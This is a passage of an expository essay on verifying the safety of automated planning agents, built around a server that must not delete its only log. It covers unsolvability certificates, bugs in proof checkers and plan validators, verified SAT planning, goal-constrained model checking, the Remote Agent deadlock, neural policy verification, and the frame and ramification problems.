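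Suppose `delete` requires only `log` and `key`, and the agent can also eject the backup disk, after which it cannot make a backup. If it ejects the disk before copying the log, nothing is lost yet, but it can no longer achieve the goal without deleting the only copy. A planner that discards only forbidden states could keep searching from this state, and on a server with many logs it might try a huge number of combinations before giving up.

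Steinmetz and colleagues designed a method that learns from the search so far which states necessarily lead to the avoid condition, so the planner can discard them too. They also built abstractions that detect when the condition can no longer be avoided. Another approach, compilation, builds the avoid condition into the model, for example by making its negation a precondition of every action and part of the goal. In a large experiment, the new techniques often did better than compilation and simply discarding forbidden states.

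A plan that avoids a condition does not prove that the agent can't reach that condition through other actions, so anyone relying on the plan must make sure the agent follows it.

### Certificates of unsolvability

Anyone can check a plan by carrying it out in the model, but when a planner reports that no plan exists, there is nothing comparable to check. The report may be the result of a bug. To discourage guessing, the first international competition for proving unsolvability, in 2016, disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly reported one of the domain's problems as unsolvable.

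Eriksson and colleagues addressed this by having the planner output a certificate. In its basic form, this is a formula φ describing an inductive set. A separate program then checks that

1. the initial state satisfies φ,
2. no goal state satisfies φ,
3. no action leads from a state that satisfies φ to one that does not.

For a safety proof, the goal is the forbidden condition.

In the third test, the checker uses two copies of each fluent, one for its value before the action and one, marked with a prime, for its value after it. The formula for `delete`, in the original three-fluent model, is

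log ∧ copied ∧ key ∧ ¬log′ ∧ (copied′ ↔ copied) ∧ (key′ ↔ key).

Together with φ = log ∨ copied, this must imply log′ ∨ copied′. The implication holds because copied is true before the action and keeps its value. The checker repeats the test for `copy` and `request_key`, and needs no information about how the planner found φ.

Such tests can be extremely slow for arbitrary formulas, so Eriksson and colleagues use restricted forms that a program can check in polynomial time, such as BDDs, formulas whose clauses contain at most two fluents (negated or not), and Horn formulas, whose clauses contain at most one fluent that is not negated. Symbolic search, delete relaxation, the pairwise method and several kinds of abstraction can produce certificates in these forms with little extra computation. When delete relaxation proves a state unreachable, the certificate is a formula requiring all the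 fluents it never reached to be false. For the pairwise method, the formula requires that the two fluents in each unreachable pair are never both true.

A certificate can be far larger than the planning problem, and this is probably unavoidable. If every unsolvable problem had a certificate of polynomial size that a program could check in polynomial time, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, which few computer scientists believe.

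Eriksson and colleagues tested the idea on 702 unsolvable problems with Fast Downward, a widely used planner. They ran its A* search, a standard algorithm for finding optimal plans, with a delete-relaxation estimate called hmax and with a form of abstraction called merge-and-shrink. For each problem, the planner had 30 minutes and the checker had four hours, each with 2 GiB of memory.

| Estimate | Solved without certificates | Solved with certificates | Certificates checked successfully |
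|---|---|---|---|
| hmax | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

The checker confirmed 58% of the original answers with hmax and 70% with merge-and-shrink. The added running time was modest on most problems, and checking time grew roughly in proportion to certificate size. All failed checks of hmax certificates ran out of time. For merge-and-shrink, about 70% of the failed checks ran out of time and the rest ran out of memory. This is a good result for a first prototype, but users would still have had to trust many answers without a completed check.

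These certificates were also hard to combine. A search might use merge-and-shrink to rule out some states and h² to rule out others, but the first method produces BDDs and the second produces clauses that may have no compact BDD. In *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018) therefore replaced the single set with a proof of small steps, which shows that certain states are dead, meaning that no plan passes through them. The checker verifies a few basic facts about sets of states, then applies fixed rules. One rule is that if every action from a set S leads back into S or to a dead state, and every goal state in S is dead, then all of S is dead. If the initial state is dead, the problem is unsolvable. Different parts of the proof can use different representations, and if the proof is invalid, the checker can identify the faulty step.

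### Errors in the checker, and newer proof formats

Checkers can also have bugs. Nicodemus found a critical one in Helve, a C++ checker for the 2018 proof system. One rule requires Helve to confirm that one set of actions is contained in another, but a programming error made it compare the second set with itself. Helve therefore accepted any such claim, including that the set of all actions is contained in the empty set. A proof can use this false claim to derive that no action leads out of the initial state, making almost any problem appear unsolvable. Helve rejects the simplest version of this proof because of an unrelated restriction, but Nicodemus notes that the proof can be adapted to particular problems. The bug is especially serious for safety claims because it could make a reachable forbidden state look provably unreachable.

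Nicodemus discovered the bug while writing a replacement checker in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant, and proving it correct. At the time of the thesis, the new checker could not yet process real certificates because the code for representing sets of states was missing. The project's undated page, *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, describes the checker as implemented and formally verified. Even a correct checker only confirms individual answers. Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026) warn in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans* that many valid certificates do not prove the planner itself is free of errors.

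The planner can also do more of the proving. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, use linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. For the server, the invariant becomes log + copied ≥ 1. The planner outputs an invariant and three step-by-step proofs, showing that the initial state satisfies it, that actions preserve it, and that it rules out every goal state reached at a cost below some bound B. The existing program VeriPB can then check the steps. Such a certificate can show that a plan has the lowest possible cost or that no plan exists. The server's invariant rules out the forbidden condition whatever the cost of reaching it, so it works for every B.

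Dold and colleagues argue that A* can generate these proofs with modest overhead, but Nicodemus knew of no implementation in January 2026, so the claim seems to have been theoretical then. In June 2026, Traytel's *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* proved in Isabelle that the format is sound, meaning that if a certificate is valid, every plan costs at least B. Language models wrote much of the formal proof. According to the Archive of Formal Proofs entry *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, Traytel guided Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash through the soundness theorem and used Claude Fable 5 for the rest with little interaction. Isabelle checks every inference regardless of who wrote it, so humans still need to review only the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

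In all these formats, actions have no duration. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) covers actions that take time and may overlap. Wang and Abdulaziz translate the planning problem into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and run a model checker on it. A formally verified checker then tests the model checker's certificate. They also verify their implementation of the translation, since an error there could produce a valid proof about the wrong problem. Nicodemus points out that existing planners cannot produce certificates of this kind, so the method provides a new way to prove unsolvability but cannot confirm the answers those planners already give.

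The checkers for Fast Downward's certificates read only the STRIPS model that Fast Downward translates from the original PDDL, and that translation is unverified. If it omits an action, the planner and the checker will use the same incomplete model, and the checker may accept a certificate that a forbidden state is unreachable when it can be reached in the original model.

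## Verifying plans, planners and domain models

A certificate of unsolvability confirms only that a problem has no solution under a particular action model. A planning agent also relies on the plan it follows, the planner's code, the model and the program that carries out the actions. Any of these can be faulty while the others are correct.

| What someone verifies | What the result can show | What it leaves unchecked |
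|---|---|---|
| A plan | every step is applicable in the model, and the goal holds at the end | all other plans, and whether the model is true |
| The planner's code | every answer is correct for the model the planner reads | whether that model is true, and whether its plans are safe |
| The domain model | no run, or no plan for a given goal, violates a safety property | whether real actions behave as the model describes |
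| The executive or policy | the program chooses and issues actions as intended | what those actions do in the world |

"Domain model" is the usual name for an action model in this literature. An executive is the program that carries out a plan. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state without using a plan.

### Plan validators

A plan validator simulates a plan in the model and tests whether it is applicable and achieves the goal. In the server example, the validator accepts `copy`, `request_key`, `delete` but rejects `copy`, `delete`, because `key` is false when the second action begins. It also checks that the input makes sense, for example that an action that takes a file isn't given a disk. The checks are the same whether a planner, a person or a language model wrote the plan.

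Most planning competitions have used VAL, a validator written in C++. VAL handles much more than the STRIPS core, including actions with durations and changes that happen without the agent. Those features make its code long, which is a problem because people trust a validator mainly for being simpler than the planner it checks. Abdulaziz and Lammich counted 224 lines in VAL's test of whether a plan is valid, compared with 50 in their own definition of a valid plan, written in the logic of Isabelle/HOL.

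That definition uses abstract mathematical sets, so a computer cannot run it directly. Abdulaziz and Lammich replaced the sets with search algorithms and balanced trees, and proved that the replacements do not change the answer. Their final theorem is that the program accepts an input exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under the short definition. Isabelle then generated the program from the verified functions.

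They compared it with VAL and with INVAL, a validator that Patrik Haslum wrote in Common Lisp to stay close to the official meaning of PDDL. Both had bugs:

- VAL could confuse two different facts. With objects named OA, OB, O and AOB, it treated "P holds of O and AOB" as satisfying the precondition "P holds of OA and OB". The two pairs of names spell the same string when run together. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this to construct wrong plans that VAL accepted.
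- VAL sometimes rejected a valid plan if one of its actions had no preconditions, as `request_key` has none.
- VAL crashed on 111 competition problems.
- INVAL never finished on models whose type declarations form a circle, if its type checker was on.

The first bug is the most dangerous. On a server with files `log` and `loga` and backup disks `b` and `ab`, a validator with this bug could treat a backup of `log` on disk `ab` as a backup of `loga` on disk `b`, and accept a plan that deletes the only copy of `loga`. Apart from the crashes, none of these bugs had shown up on the competition problems, so years of use on standard benchmarks would not have revealed them.

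The verified validator is also fast enough to use. In the visitall domain, where all three programs accepted the same 70 plans, its slowest check took about two and a half times as long as VAL's slowest and about a fortieth as long as INVAL's. Nobody has proved its parser or command-line interface correct, so it could still misread the file and check the wrong problem. In *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, Abdulaziz and Lammich also provide a verified validator for the format that Fast Downward translates PDDL into.

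Plans whose actions take time need more checks, because the actions can overlap. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) splits each action into an instantaneous start, an instantaneous end, and a condition that must hold in between. For example, a lift's doors must stay closed while it moves. Whenever an action starts or ends, the validator tests the relevant preconditions and the conditions of all actions in progress, and it rejects simultaneous changes that interfere with each other.

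VAL requires the user to set a minimum gap between interfering actions, and it rejects valid plans if the gap is too large. Abdulaziz and Koller's verified validator calculates with exact fractions and needs no such setting. Its results matched VAL's on every plan they tested. It was always slower than VAL, but never took more than a second.

A validator takes the model as given. If a modeller forgets to make `copied` a precondition of `delete`, any correct validator will accept the plan `request_key`, `delete`, which destroys the only copy.

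### A verified planner

Validating individual plans does not help when a planner reports that no plan exists. One remedy is to use certificates, and the other is to prove the planner correct, which covers all its answers in advance.

Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, did this for a planner that translates planning problems into propositional formulas. For a chosen number of steps h, the formula has a copy of each fluent for every point in time and a variable for each action at each step. On the server with h = 2, the formula includes these parts about deletion in the second step:

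- delete₁ → log₁ ∧ copied₁ ∧ key₁ (the preconditions hold before the action),
- delete₁ → ¬log₂ (the effect holds after it),
- log₁ ∧ ¬log₂ → delete₁ (the log disappears only if the agent deletes it).

The last line is the frame assumption, which the formula must include explicitly. If the translation left it out, the solver could satisfy the goal by having the log disappear without any action deleting it. Actions that do not interfere can share a step, so the agent can copy the log and request the key in the first step and delete the log in the second.

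If a faulty translation has too few constraints, the solver finds plans that do not work, which a validator would catch. Too many constraints make the solver miss plans that do work, and the planner wrongly reports that none exists. When the goal is a forbidden condition, that report looks like a proof of safety even though the condition is reachable.

Abdulaziz and Kurz proved that if a plan of at most h actions exists, their translation produces a satisfiable formula, and that every satisfying assignment decodes to a plan that works. The translation passes through several intermediate formats, and they proved each stage correct separately, down to the numbered variables in the file that the solver reads. The finished program has about 1,200 lines, and the proof has about 17,500.

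The solver in the middle can be any unverified one, because a bug in it may prevent the system from answering but can't cause a wrong answer. If the solver returns a satisfying assignment, the verified decoder checks it before turning it into a plan. If the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, it must supply a certificate, which a separate verified program checks.

Abdulaziz and Kurz used their planner as a reference to test Madagascar, a leading planner of the same type. In at least 24 cases, Madagascar produced an unsatisfiable formula even though a plan existed within the step limit. It had added constraints that wrongly prevented certain actions from occurring in the same step.

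They also compared how many formulas the solver Kissat could solve with each translation, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per formula. The figures below give the results for some of the benchmark sets and the totals for all 26.

| Benchmark set | Satisfiable, Madagascar | Satisfiable, verified | Unsatisfiable, Madagascar | Unsatisfiable, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| newopen | 3,128 | 2,897 | 2,214 | 2,205 |
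| logistics | 986 | 358 | 1,031 | 452 |
| rover | 270 | 233 | 172 | 121 |
| Transport | 78 | 2 | 134 | 18 |
| pegsol | 114 | 3 | 200 | 237 |
| All 26 sets | 6,103 | 4,015 | 6,046 | 3,952 |

The totals make the verified planner look better than it is, because newopen is by far the largest set and the two translations do almost equally well on it. On the other 25 sets, the verified translation led to 2,865 answers and Madagascar's to 6,807. The main obstacle was memory, since the verified program builds the whole formula before writing any of it out. When it finished, Kissat usually solved its formula faster than Madagascar's. So the disadvantage of verification here seems to come mostly from the programming language and data structures, which later versions could improve.

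The guarantee applies to problems in Fast Downward's translated format, not the original PDDL, and it excludes actions with conditional effects. As with other SAT-based planners, proving that no plan of any length exists also requires an upper bound on the length of a shortest plan. Abdulaziz had also worked on verified algorithms for computing such bounds.

### Model checking and false counterexamples

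A domain model can be dangerous even when the plan is valid and the planner is correct. Engineers often examine the model itself with a model checker, a program that searches every run of a formal model for one that violates a stated property (a counterexample). Checking that a forbidden condition never holds is the reachability question from the previous section.

In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (2018), Shrinah and Eder object that many of these counterexamples are irrelevant. In one of their examples, starting a microwave oven with the door open leads to an error, so the model checker returns that single action as a counterexample. A planner whose goal is to heat food would always close the door first, because the error state does not achieve the goal.

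Shrinah and Eder find the same problem in an earlier study by Smith and colleagues, who used the model checker Spin to study a space mission. The planner had to schedule five activities that produce data. The buffer held four blocks of data, and two other activities could free space. Spin found a run that scheduled the two space-freeing activities first, while the buffer was still empty, and then got stuck after filling it with four blocks. Shrinah and Eder point out that a planner would discard this sequence because it never schedules the fifth data-producing activity.

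They worry that a designer who tries to remove every such counterexample may restrict the model so much that it rules out useful plans, or may spend so long on irrelevant cases that real ones go unnoticed. They therefore count a run as a valid counterexample only if it violates the safety property, achieves the planner's goal, and is non-redundant, meaning that no part of it would achieve the goal by itself.

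To find such runs with a model checker, they change its input in two ways. If p is the safety property and g is the goal, they ask the tool to verify

¬(F ¬p ∧ F g),

where F means "at some point in the run". A counterexample to this formula is a run in which p fails at some point and g holds at some point. They also add ¬g to the preconditions of every action, so that a run stops as soon as it achieves the goal. Alternatively, an ordinary planner can look for a plan that achieves the goal and violates the property along the way.

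Shrinah and Eder tested the method on a competition problem about cave diving. A diver can carry four oxygen tanks and uses up one for each swim or photograph. The safety property is that the diver is never inside the cave without a full tank within reach.

| Condition on the run | Counterexample found |
|---|---|
| No goal | prepare one tank, enter the water, swim into the cave |
| Goal: take the photo | prepare two tanks, enter, swim in, take the photo |
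| Goal: take the photo and return to the surface | complete the dive with four tanks, then go back in with the last one |
| The same goal, and the run stops there | none |

The fourth result shows that no plan for this goal drowns the diver, but drowning is still reachable in the model. The diver survives because the goal includes the requirement to surface, and the second row shows what happens if someone leaves that requirement out.

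Verifying a model for one goal may imply little about the next. Suppose that on the server, `delete` requires `log` and `key` but no backup, and the agent's only task is to get a key. Every run stops when the agent has the key, before it can delete anything, so the model passes. The next task starts in the state {log, key}, where a single `delete` loses the log. A full verification would have to cover every goal and every state in which the agent might start on it.

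The construction also allows some runs that the definition of a valid counterexample excludes. Adding ¬g to the preconditions prevents unnecessary steps after the goal is reached, but not before. If `delete` required neither a key nor a backup, the run `delete`, `request_key` would lose the log and then achieve the goal of having a key. The modified model allows this run, although `request_key` alone would have been enough. Shrinah and Eder's proof that their method returns only valid counterexamples does not seem to rule out such cases. Erring in this direction is safer, because many planners produce plans with unnecessary steps, and Shrinah and Eder's guarantee covers only planners that don't.

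Their "false" counterexamples can also be informative. The microwave can be started with its door open, and a person or another program might do that even if the planner would not. The data buffer can get permanently stuck, which matters if an agent begins acting before it has a complete plan or switches plans halfway through. I would use goal-constrained verification to debug a model for a known planner with a fixed list of goals. Showing that a forbidden state is unreachable whatever the agent does requires unconstrained verification.

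Adding the goal does not reliably reduce the search either. In experiments with artificial models, Spin examined fewer states with the goal added when there was no violation, because each run stopped at the goal. When there was a violation, it examined more, because it had to continue until it also reached the goal or established that it could not.

Shrinah and Eder translated the cave-diving model from PDDL into Spin's language without verifying the translation, so the result holds for the original model only if the translation is correct. A model checker, like a validator, also cannot detect that a real tank holds less oxygen than the model assumes.

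### NASA's Remote Agent

A correct plan based on an accurate model can still fail if the program that carries it out has a bug. NASA ran into this problem with Remote Agent, software that planned and carried out activities on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft during a May 1999 experiment.

Before the flight, Havelund, Lowry and Penix used Spin to check part of the executive, the component that ran the plans. As they describe in *Formal Analysis of a Space-Craft Controller Using SPIN* (2001), they hand-translated the Lisp code that managed parallel tasks into Spin's language, simplifying it so that Spin could explore every order in which the tasks might run. They found five previously unknown errors, all in how tasks interacted, and one exposed a major design flaw. The programmers believed they would not have found these errors otherwise.

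In one type of error, a task checked whether an event had occurred and, if not, went to sleep until it did. If the event occurred after the check but before the task fell asleep, the task missed the signal and could wait forever. Ordinary tests rarely catch this because the event has to occur within that very short interval.

Remote Agent stopped making progress during the experiment, 96 million kilometres from Earth, because of a deadlock in a part of the software that the first study had not covered. The deadlock had the same form as one of the five errors found before launch. Havelund and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (2000) that a second verification effort, begun after the failure, found the error quickly. The first study's findings were correct for the code it examined, but nobody had applied them to the neighbouring code.

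An action model has no fluents for sleeping tasks or missed signals, so the executive would still have stopped even if a validator, a verified planner and a model checker run on the domain model had all produced correct results.

### Decisions and their effects

Engineers control the executive's code but not the environment it acts on. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes verifying an agent's choices separately from their results. It considers systems in which one component makes decisions for explicit reasons, based on beliefs and goals, and a separate control system handles continuous motion.

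The usual safety property is □¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment". Dennis and colleagues replace it with

□B¬bad,

where B means "the agent believes". A correct agent in this sense never deliberately chooses something that it believes to be unsafe. To check this, they work out from the program what information the agent can receive, then let a model checker try every combination of inputs, including combinations that may never occur. They can sometimes run the check on the actual program instead of a hand-made model, which is slower but removes the translation step that the Remote Agent team needed.

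Suppose the agent on the server believes `copied` whenever the backup command reports success, and deletes the log only when it believes `copied`. The verification succeeds. But if the disk is full and the command writes an empty file while still reporting success, the agent deletes the only copy of the log, even though its decision was correct given its information.

To get from one property to the other, one needs an extra premise:

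□(B¬bad → ¬bad).

This is the claim that whenever the agent believes nothing is wrong, nothing is wrong. It is about sensors, commands and other programs, so verifying the agent does not support it. Dennis and colleagues accept this limit, describing their guarantees as "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

They have two good reasons for the separation. First, a combined model of the agent and its surroundings also rests on assumptions about the world, but these are inside a large program where users, and even the modellers, may overlook them. Keeping the two apart forces someone to write those assumptions down. Second, when software replaces a human pilot or operator, it is useful to know whether it would make the decisions a human should make with the same information. But for a forbidden state like the loss of the log, what matters is whether the log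 survives, and that conclusion depends heavily on the extra premise.

### Learned policies

Some agents use a neural network, trained in advance, to choose an action in each state instead of searching for a plan. There is then no plan to validate and no list of beliefs and reasons to inspect, but one can still ask which states the agent reaches if it always follows the network.

A policy can avoid a forbidden state even when that state is reachable in the model. Suppose again that `delete` requires only `log` and `key`. The forbidden state {key} is reachable in the model. But a policy that copies the log, requests a key and then deletes the log visits only {log}, {log, copied}, {log, copied, key} and {copied, key}, all of which are safe.

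For larger models, *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) groups states by which conditions, called predicates, they satisfy. The abstraction works as it does for a whole model, except that it counts only the actions the policy would choose. If no forbidden group is reachable, the policy is safe in the model.

With "`log` or `copied`" as the only predicate, the server has two groups of states. The proof must show that the policy never moves from the safe group to the other one. Only `delete` could cause that move, and only in the state {log, key}, so we need to check whether the network chooses `delete` there. With three fluents, we can run the network on that state to find out. When a group contains a huge number of states with numerical variables, the method uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas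 with arithmetic can be satisfied. The formula has to describe the network as well as the action, which makes each query slow, so Vinzent and colleagues first try faster approximate tests that can often make the exact query unnecessary.

Another approach unrolls the policy's behaviour for a fixed number of steps and looks for a violation, as SAT-based planners do. The solver must then handle many copies of the network at once, whereas predicate abstraction needs only one decision at a time.

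In this first version, people had to supply the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated the choice in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction: CEGAR*, using counterexample-guided refinement. An abstract path to a forbidden state may fail because the actions don't connect, as in ordinary abstraction, or because the network would choose a different action at some step. The method uses either kind of failure to find a new predicate. In their experiments, it was the only method that proved any policy safe.

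Such a proof applies to one trained network. Even slight retraining may produce a network that chooses `delete` in {log, key}, so the new network has to be verified again. The proof also assumes that the network receives the true state. If a faulty sensor reports a backup that doesn't exist, the policy may request a key and delete the log, as it would if the backup existed.

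## The frame assumption: effects and preconditions left out

Every check described so far relies on the action model's lists of effects and preconditions being complete. The STRIPS transition rule includes the frame assumption, but anyone writing the same model in ordinary logic has to state it explicitly.

### The frame problem

In logic, the effect of `copy` is an axiom: if the agent can perform `copy` in situation w, then `copied` is true in the resulting situation, do(copy, w). The axiom does not determine whether the agent still has its key afterwards, so it is not enough to prove that the plan `request_key`, `copy`, `delete` works.

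McCarthy and Hayes ran into this gap with a plan to look up a telephone number and dial it. As Schubert (1990) recounts in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, their axioms didn't rule out that looking up the number would make the caller's telephone disappear, so they had to add that it doesn't. Such statements are called frame axioms, and the original frame problem is that a model needs so many of them.

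The server has three actions and three fluents, which makes nine pairs. Each action changes one fluent, so six frame axioms are needed:

- `request_key` leaves `log` and `copied` as they were,
- `copy` leaves `log` and `key` as they were,
- `delete` leaves `copied` and `key` as they were.

With 200 logs there are 401 actions, 401 fluents and 160,400 non-effects. Using variables for the files reduces these to eight general axioms, but every new kind of action still needs an axiom for almost every kind of fluent. With n actions and m fluents, the total is close to mn.

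It is preferable to state a single default, that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Murray Shanahan calls this the common sense law of inertia in *The Frame Problem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A default with an open-ended list of exceptions has to give up conclusions when a new exception turns up. Classical logic cannot express such a default, because adding a formula to a classical theory never removes a conclusion.

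### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy proposed a way to make persistence the default. A fact is abnormal with respect to an action if the action stops it from being true. One axiom then covers all persistence: a true fact stays true after an action unless it is abnormal with respect to that action. To keep abnormalities rare, McCarthy accepted only conclusions that hold in every minimal model. A model here is a complete course of events that fits the axioms, and it is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own.

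Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a short story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting a loaded gun kills the person. The person should be dead at the end, but the axioms have two minimal models.

| Model | While waiting | On shooting | The one abnormality |
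|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | nothing changes | the person dies | `alive`, when shooting |
| Rival | the gun becomes unloaded | the person survives | `loaded`, when waiting |

Neither model has fewer abnormalities than the other, so neither rules the other out. We can conclude only that either the gun became unloaded or the person died. Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in the other default logics they examined, so the problem was not specific to one formalism.

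The server plan has the same weakness. Suppose that, under the axioms, `delete` removes the log if `log`, `copied` and `key` are all true. In the intended model of `request_key`, `copy`, `delete`, the only abnormality is that the log disappears on deletion. In a second model, the key expires during copying, so the log is never deleted. In a third, the log disappears while the agent is requesting the key, before any backup exists. Each model has one abnormality during the plan, so minimizing change proves neither that the plan works nor that the data is safe.

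More elaborate rules for choosing among models followed. Schubert reports that Hanks and McDermott remarked that finding the right rule always seems to require already knowing which model it should select. Erik Sandewall later collected about a dozen test stories and found in 1991 that most of the popular approaches failed on them.

### Reiter's successor state axiom

In *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, Reiter (1991) proposed a different approach, which he called "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the subtitle. It stays within classical logic and needs one axiom per fluent.

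For `copied`, start with the effect axiom. Here a is any action that the agent can perform in w:

a = copy → copied(do(a, w)).

No action in the model makes `copied` false, so there is no second effect axiom. Now add the completeness assumption, that the effect axioms cover every way in which an action can change the fluent. This gives two more statements:

¬copied(w) ∧ copied(do(a, w)) → a = copy,

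copied(w) → copied(do(a, w)).

According to the first, only copying can create a backup. According to the second, no action destroys one. Together with the effect axiom, they are equivalent to the successor state axiom

copied(do(a, w)) ↔ a = copy ∨ copied(w).

For the left-to-right direction, suppose there is a backup after the action. Either there was one before, or the action created it, in which case the action was `copy`. For the right-to-left direction, copying creates a backup by the effect axiom, and an existing backup survives by the last of the three statements.

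In general, let A(a, w) be the condition under which action a makes a fluent F true, and let D(a, w) be the condition under which it makes F false. Then

F(do(a, w)) ↔ A(a, w) ∨ (F(w) ∧ ¬D(a, w)).

This is the STRIPS transition rule applied to one fluent at a time. The two differ only when an action both adds and deletes a fluent. STRIPS then makes the fluent true, while in logic the two effect axioms contradict each other, so the modeller has to exclude the case. For `log`, the axiom is log(do(a, w)) ↔ log(w) ∧ a ≠ delete. The server needs three such axioms. With 200 logs, it needs 401 instead of 160,400 statements about non-effects.

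The completeness assumption alone lets the modeller omit separate frame axioms, and nothing in the effect axioms supports it. "Copying creates a backup" is true whether or not requesting a key empties the server's backup folder. If the modeller never thought of that effect, the successor state axiom for `copied` still rules it out, just as it would if someone had tested the server and found that requesting a key leaves the folder intact.

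The safety proof depends on what the modeller believes cannot happen. The invariant "`log` or `copied`" follows from the initial state and three premises: only `delete` removes the log, `delete` requires a backup, and no action removes a backup. None of these premises is an effect axiom, so the proof would still hold without the model's descriptions of what `copy`, `request_key` and `delete` achieve.

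### Explanation closure

The two statements derived from the completeness assumption are examples of what Schubert calls explanation closure axioms, each of which lists all the actions that could explain a given kind of change. His example, which follows earlier work by Andrew Haas, is a robot holding an object. If the robot no longer holds the object after an action, that action must have been putting it down or dropping it. So if the action was walking across the room, the robot is still holding the object.

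The same reasoning solves the Yale shooting problem. In Schubert (1994), *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, a loaded gun stops being loaded only if the agent fires it, unloads it or spins it. The agent does none of these while waiting, so the gun is still loaded when the agent fires it, and the victim dies. This proof doesn't require comparing models. Closure axioms also take up only about as much space as the effect axioms, because they list the few actions that can change each fluent rather than the many fluents that each action leaves unchanged.

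*Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996) contrasts Reiter's approach with Schubert's. Reiter can generate closure axioms mechanically, but only for a restricted class of problems and using the completeness assumption. Schubert has to write them by hand because he regards them as facts about a particular domain.

Writing closure axioms by hand has an advantage over minimizing change when knowledge is incomplete. Suppose the robot drops an object that breaks if it is fragile, and nobody knows whether it is fragile. Under Schubert's closure axiom, an object breaks only if the robot drops it, so nothing follows about whether this object broke, which is correct. Minimizing change leads to the conclusion that the object didn't break, and therefore that it wasn't fragile.

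A modeller who suspects that `request_key` might empty the backup folder can do the same on the server, by writing

copied(w) ∧ ¬copied(do(a, w)) → a = request_key

and leaving out any effect axiom that settles the matter. The proof that the log is safe then fails, as it should. Unlike a STRIPS description, the axioms can leave open what an action's result is.

Schubert also answers the complaint that closure axioms require godlike knowledge. He concedes that they would if we wanted absolute certainty, but so would every other axiom about the world, including effect axioms. A painter with paint and a brush may still fail because the paint has dried out or the brush is the wrong size, yet hardly anyone refuses to write "painting a wall changes its colour" on that account. We need practical certainty, which we often have within a small space and a short time. Someone who stays in a room, for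 example, usually knows whether anyone repainted the wall. We can also make the closure true as part of a plan, such as by keeping others away. If the axioms still turn out to be wrong, we revise them.

This is a good defence of closure for ordinary planning, though revising an axiom does not restore a lost log. Schubert himself is fairly modest about closure's scope. In 1990 he restricted his main claims to predictable worlds that outside causes do not disturb, and he saw no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents. In the 1994 paper he doubts that Reiter's completeness assumption holds in realistically complex domains. It fails even in a simple domain for "the robot is next to x", because going to a table also puts the robot next to whatever stands near the table.

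### Ramifications and the linked backup

Ramifications are the indirect effects of an action. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, a spoon resting in the cup moves too. The modeller could list the spoon's new position under every action that moves the cup, but it is easier to write a single rule that anything in a cup is where the cup is. A rule like this, which every state must satisfy, is called a state constraint.

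McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, uses a simplified power plant in which a pump sends water through a header to a boiler. One constraint is that water enters the header if the power supply and pump both work and the pump is on.

When the agent turns on the pump, water should start to flow. But the constraint is also satisfied if the power supply or the pump breaks at that moment. Each of these three outcomes adds one change to the pump being on. Fangzhen Lin and Reiter had earlier defined a solution in terms of minimal change, and their definition accepts all three, so it leaves rival models, as in the Yale story.

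McIlraith gets rid of the unwanted models by treating the arrow in a constraint as a direction of influence. The constraint about the pump can then change whether water flows, but it cannot break the power supply. Her procedure compiles constraints into successor state axioms:

1. Sort the fluents into layers, so that every constraint derives a fluent from fluents in lower layers.
2. For each fluent, collect the actions that change it directly and the constraints that change it indirectly. The conditions in those constraints refer to the situation after the action.
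3. Assume that these are all the ways in which the fluent can change.
4. Combine them into a successor state axiom, as Reiter does.
5. Replace every condition about the situation after the action, using the axioms for the lower layers, until only facts from before the action remain.

The layers exist only if no fluent influences itself through a loop, which explains the "sometimes" in the title. McIlraith thinks systems without such loops are common among industrial devices that lack feedback. Step 3 again relies on the completeness assumption, which she considers reasonable for industrial equipment because it has a fixed number of components and a controlled environment.

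On the server, suppose that the backup command saves space by creating a symbolic link, a small file that only points to the log. When the agent deletes the log, the link no longer leads to any data. Let `link` be the fixed fact that backups are made this way. The constraint is

link ∧ ¬log(w) → ¬copied(w).

Here `log` belongs to the lower layer and `copied` to the upper one. By step 2, an action destroys the backup if `link` is true and the log is missing afterwards. By step 5, the log is missing afterwards if it was missing before or if the action was `delete`. If it was missing before, the constraint already made `copied` false, so only `delete` matters:

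copied(do(a, w)) ↔ a = copy ∨ (copied(w) ∧ ¬(link ∧ a = delete)).

When `link` is true, the plan `copy`, `request_key`, `delete` ends in the state {key}, and the data is lost. The original model has no fluent for links, so under that model a verified validator accepts the plan, a verified planner may propose it, and a certificate checker confirms that the loss is unreachable. The plan still achieves its goal of removing the old log, so the agent has no failed step to notice.

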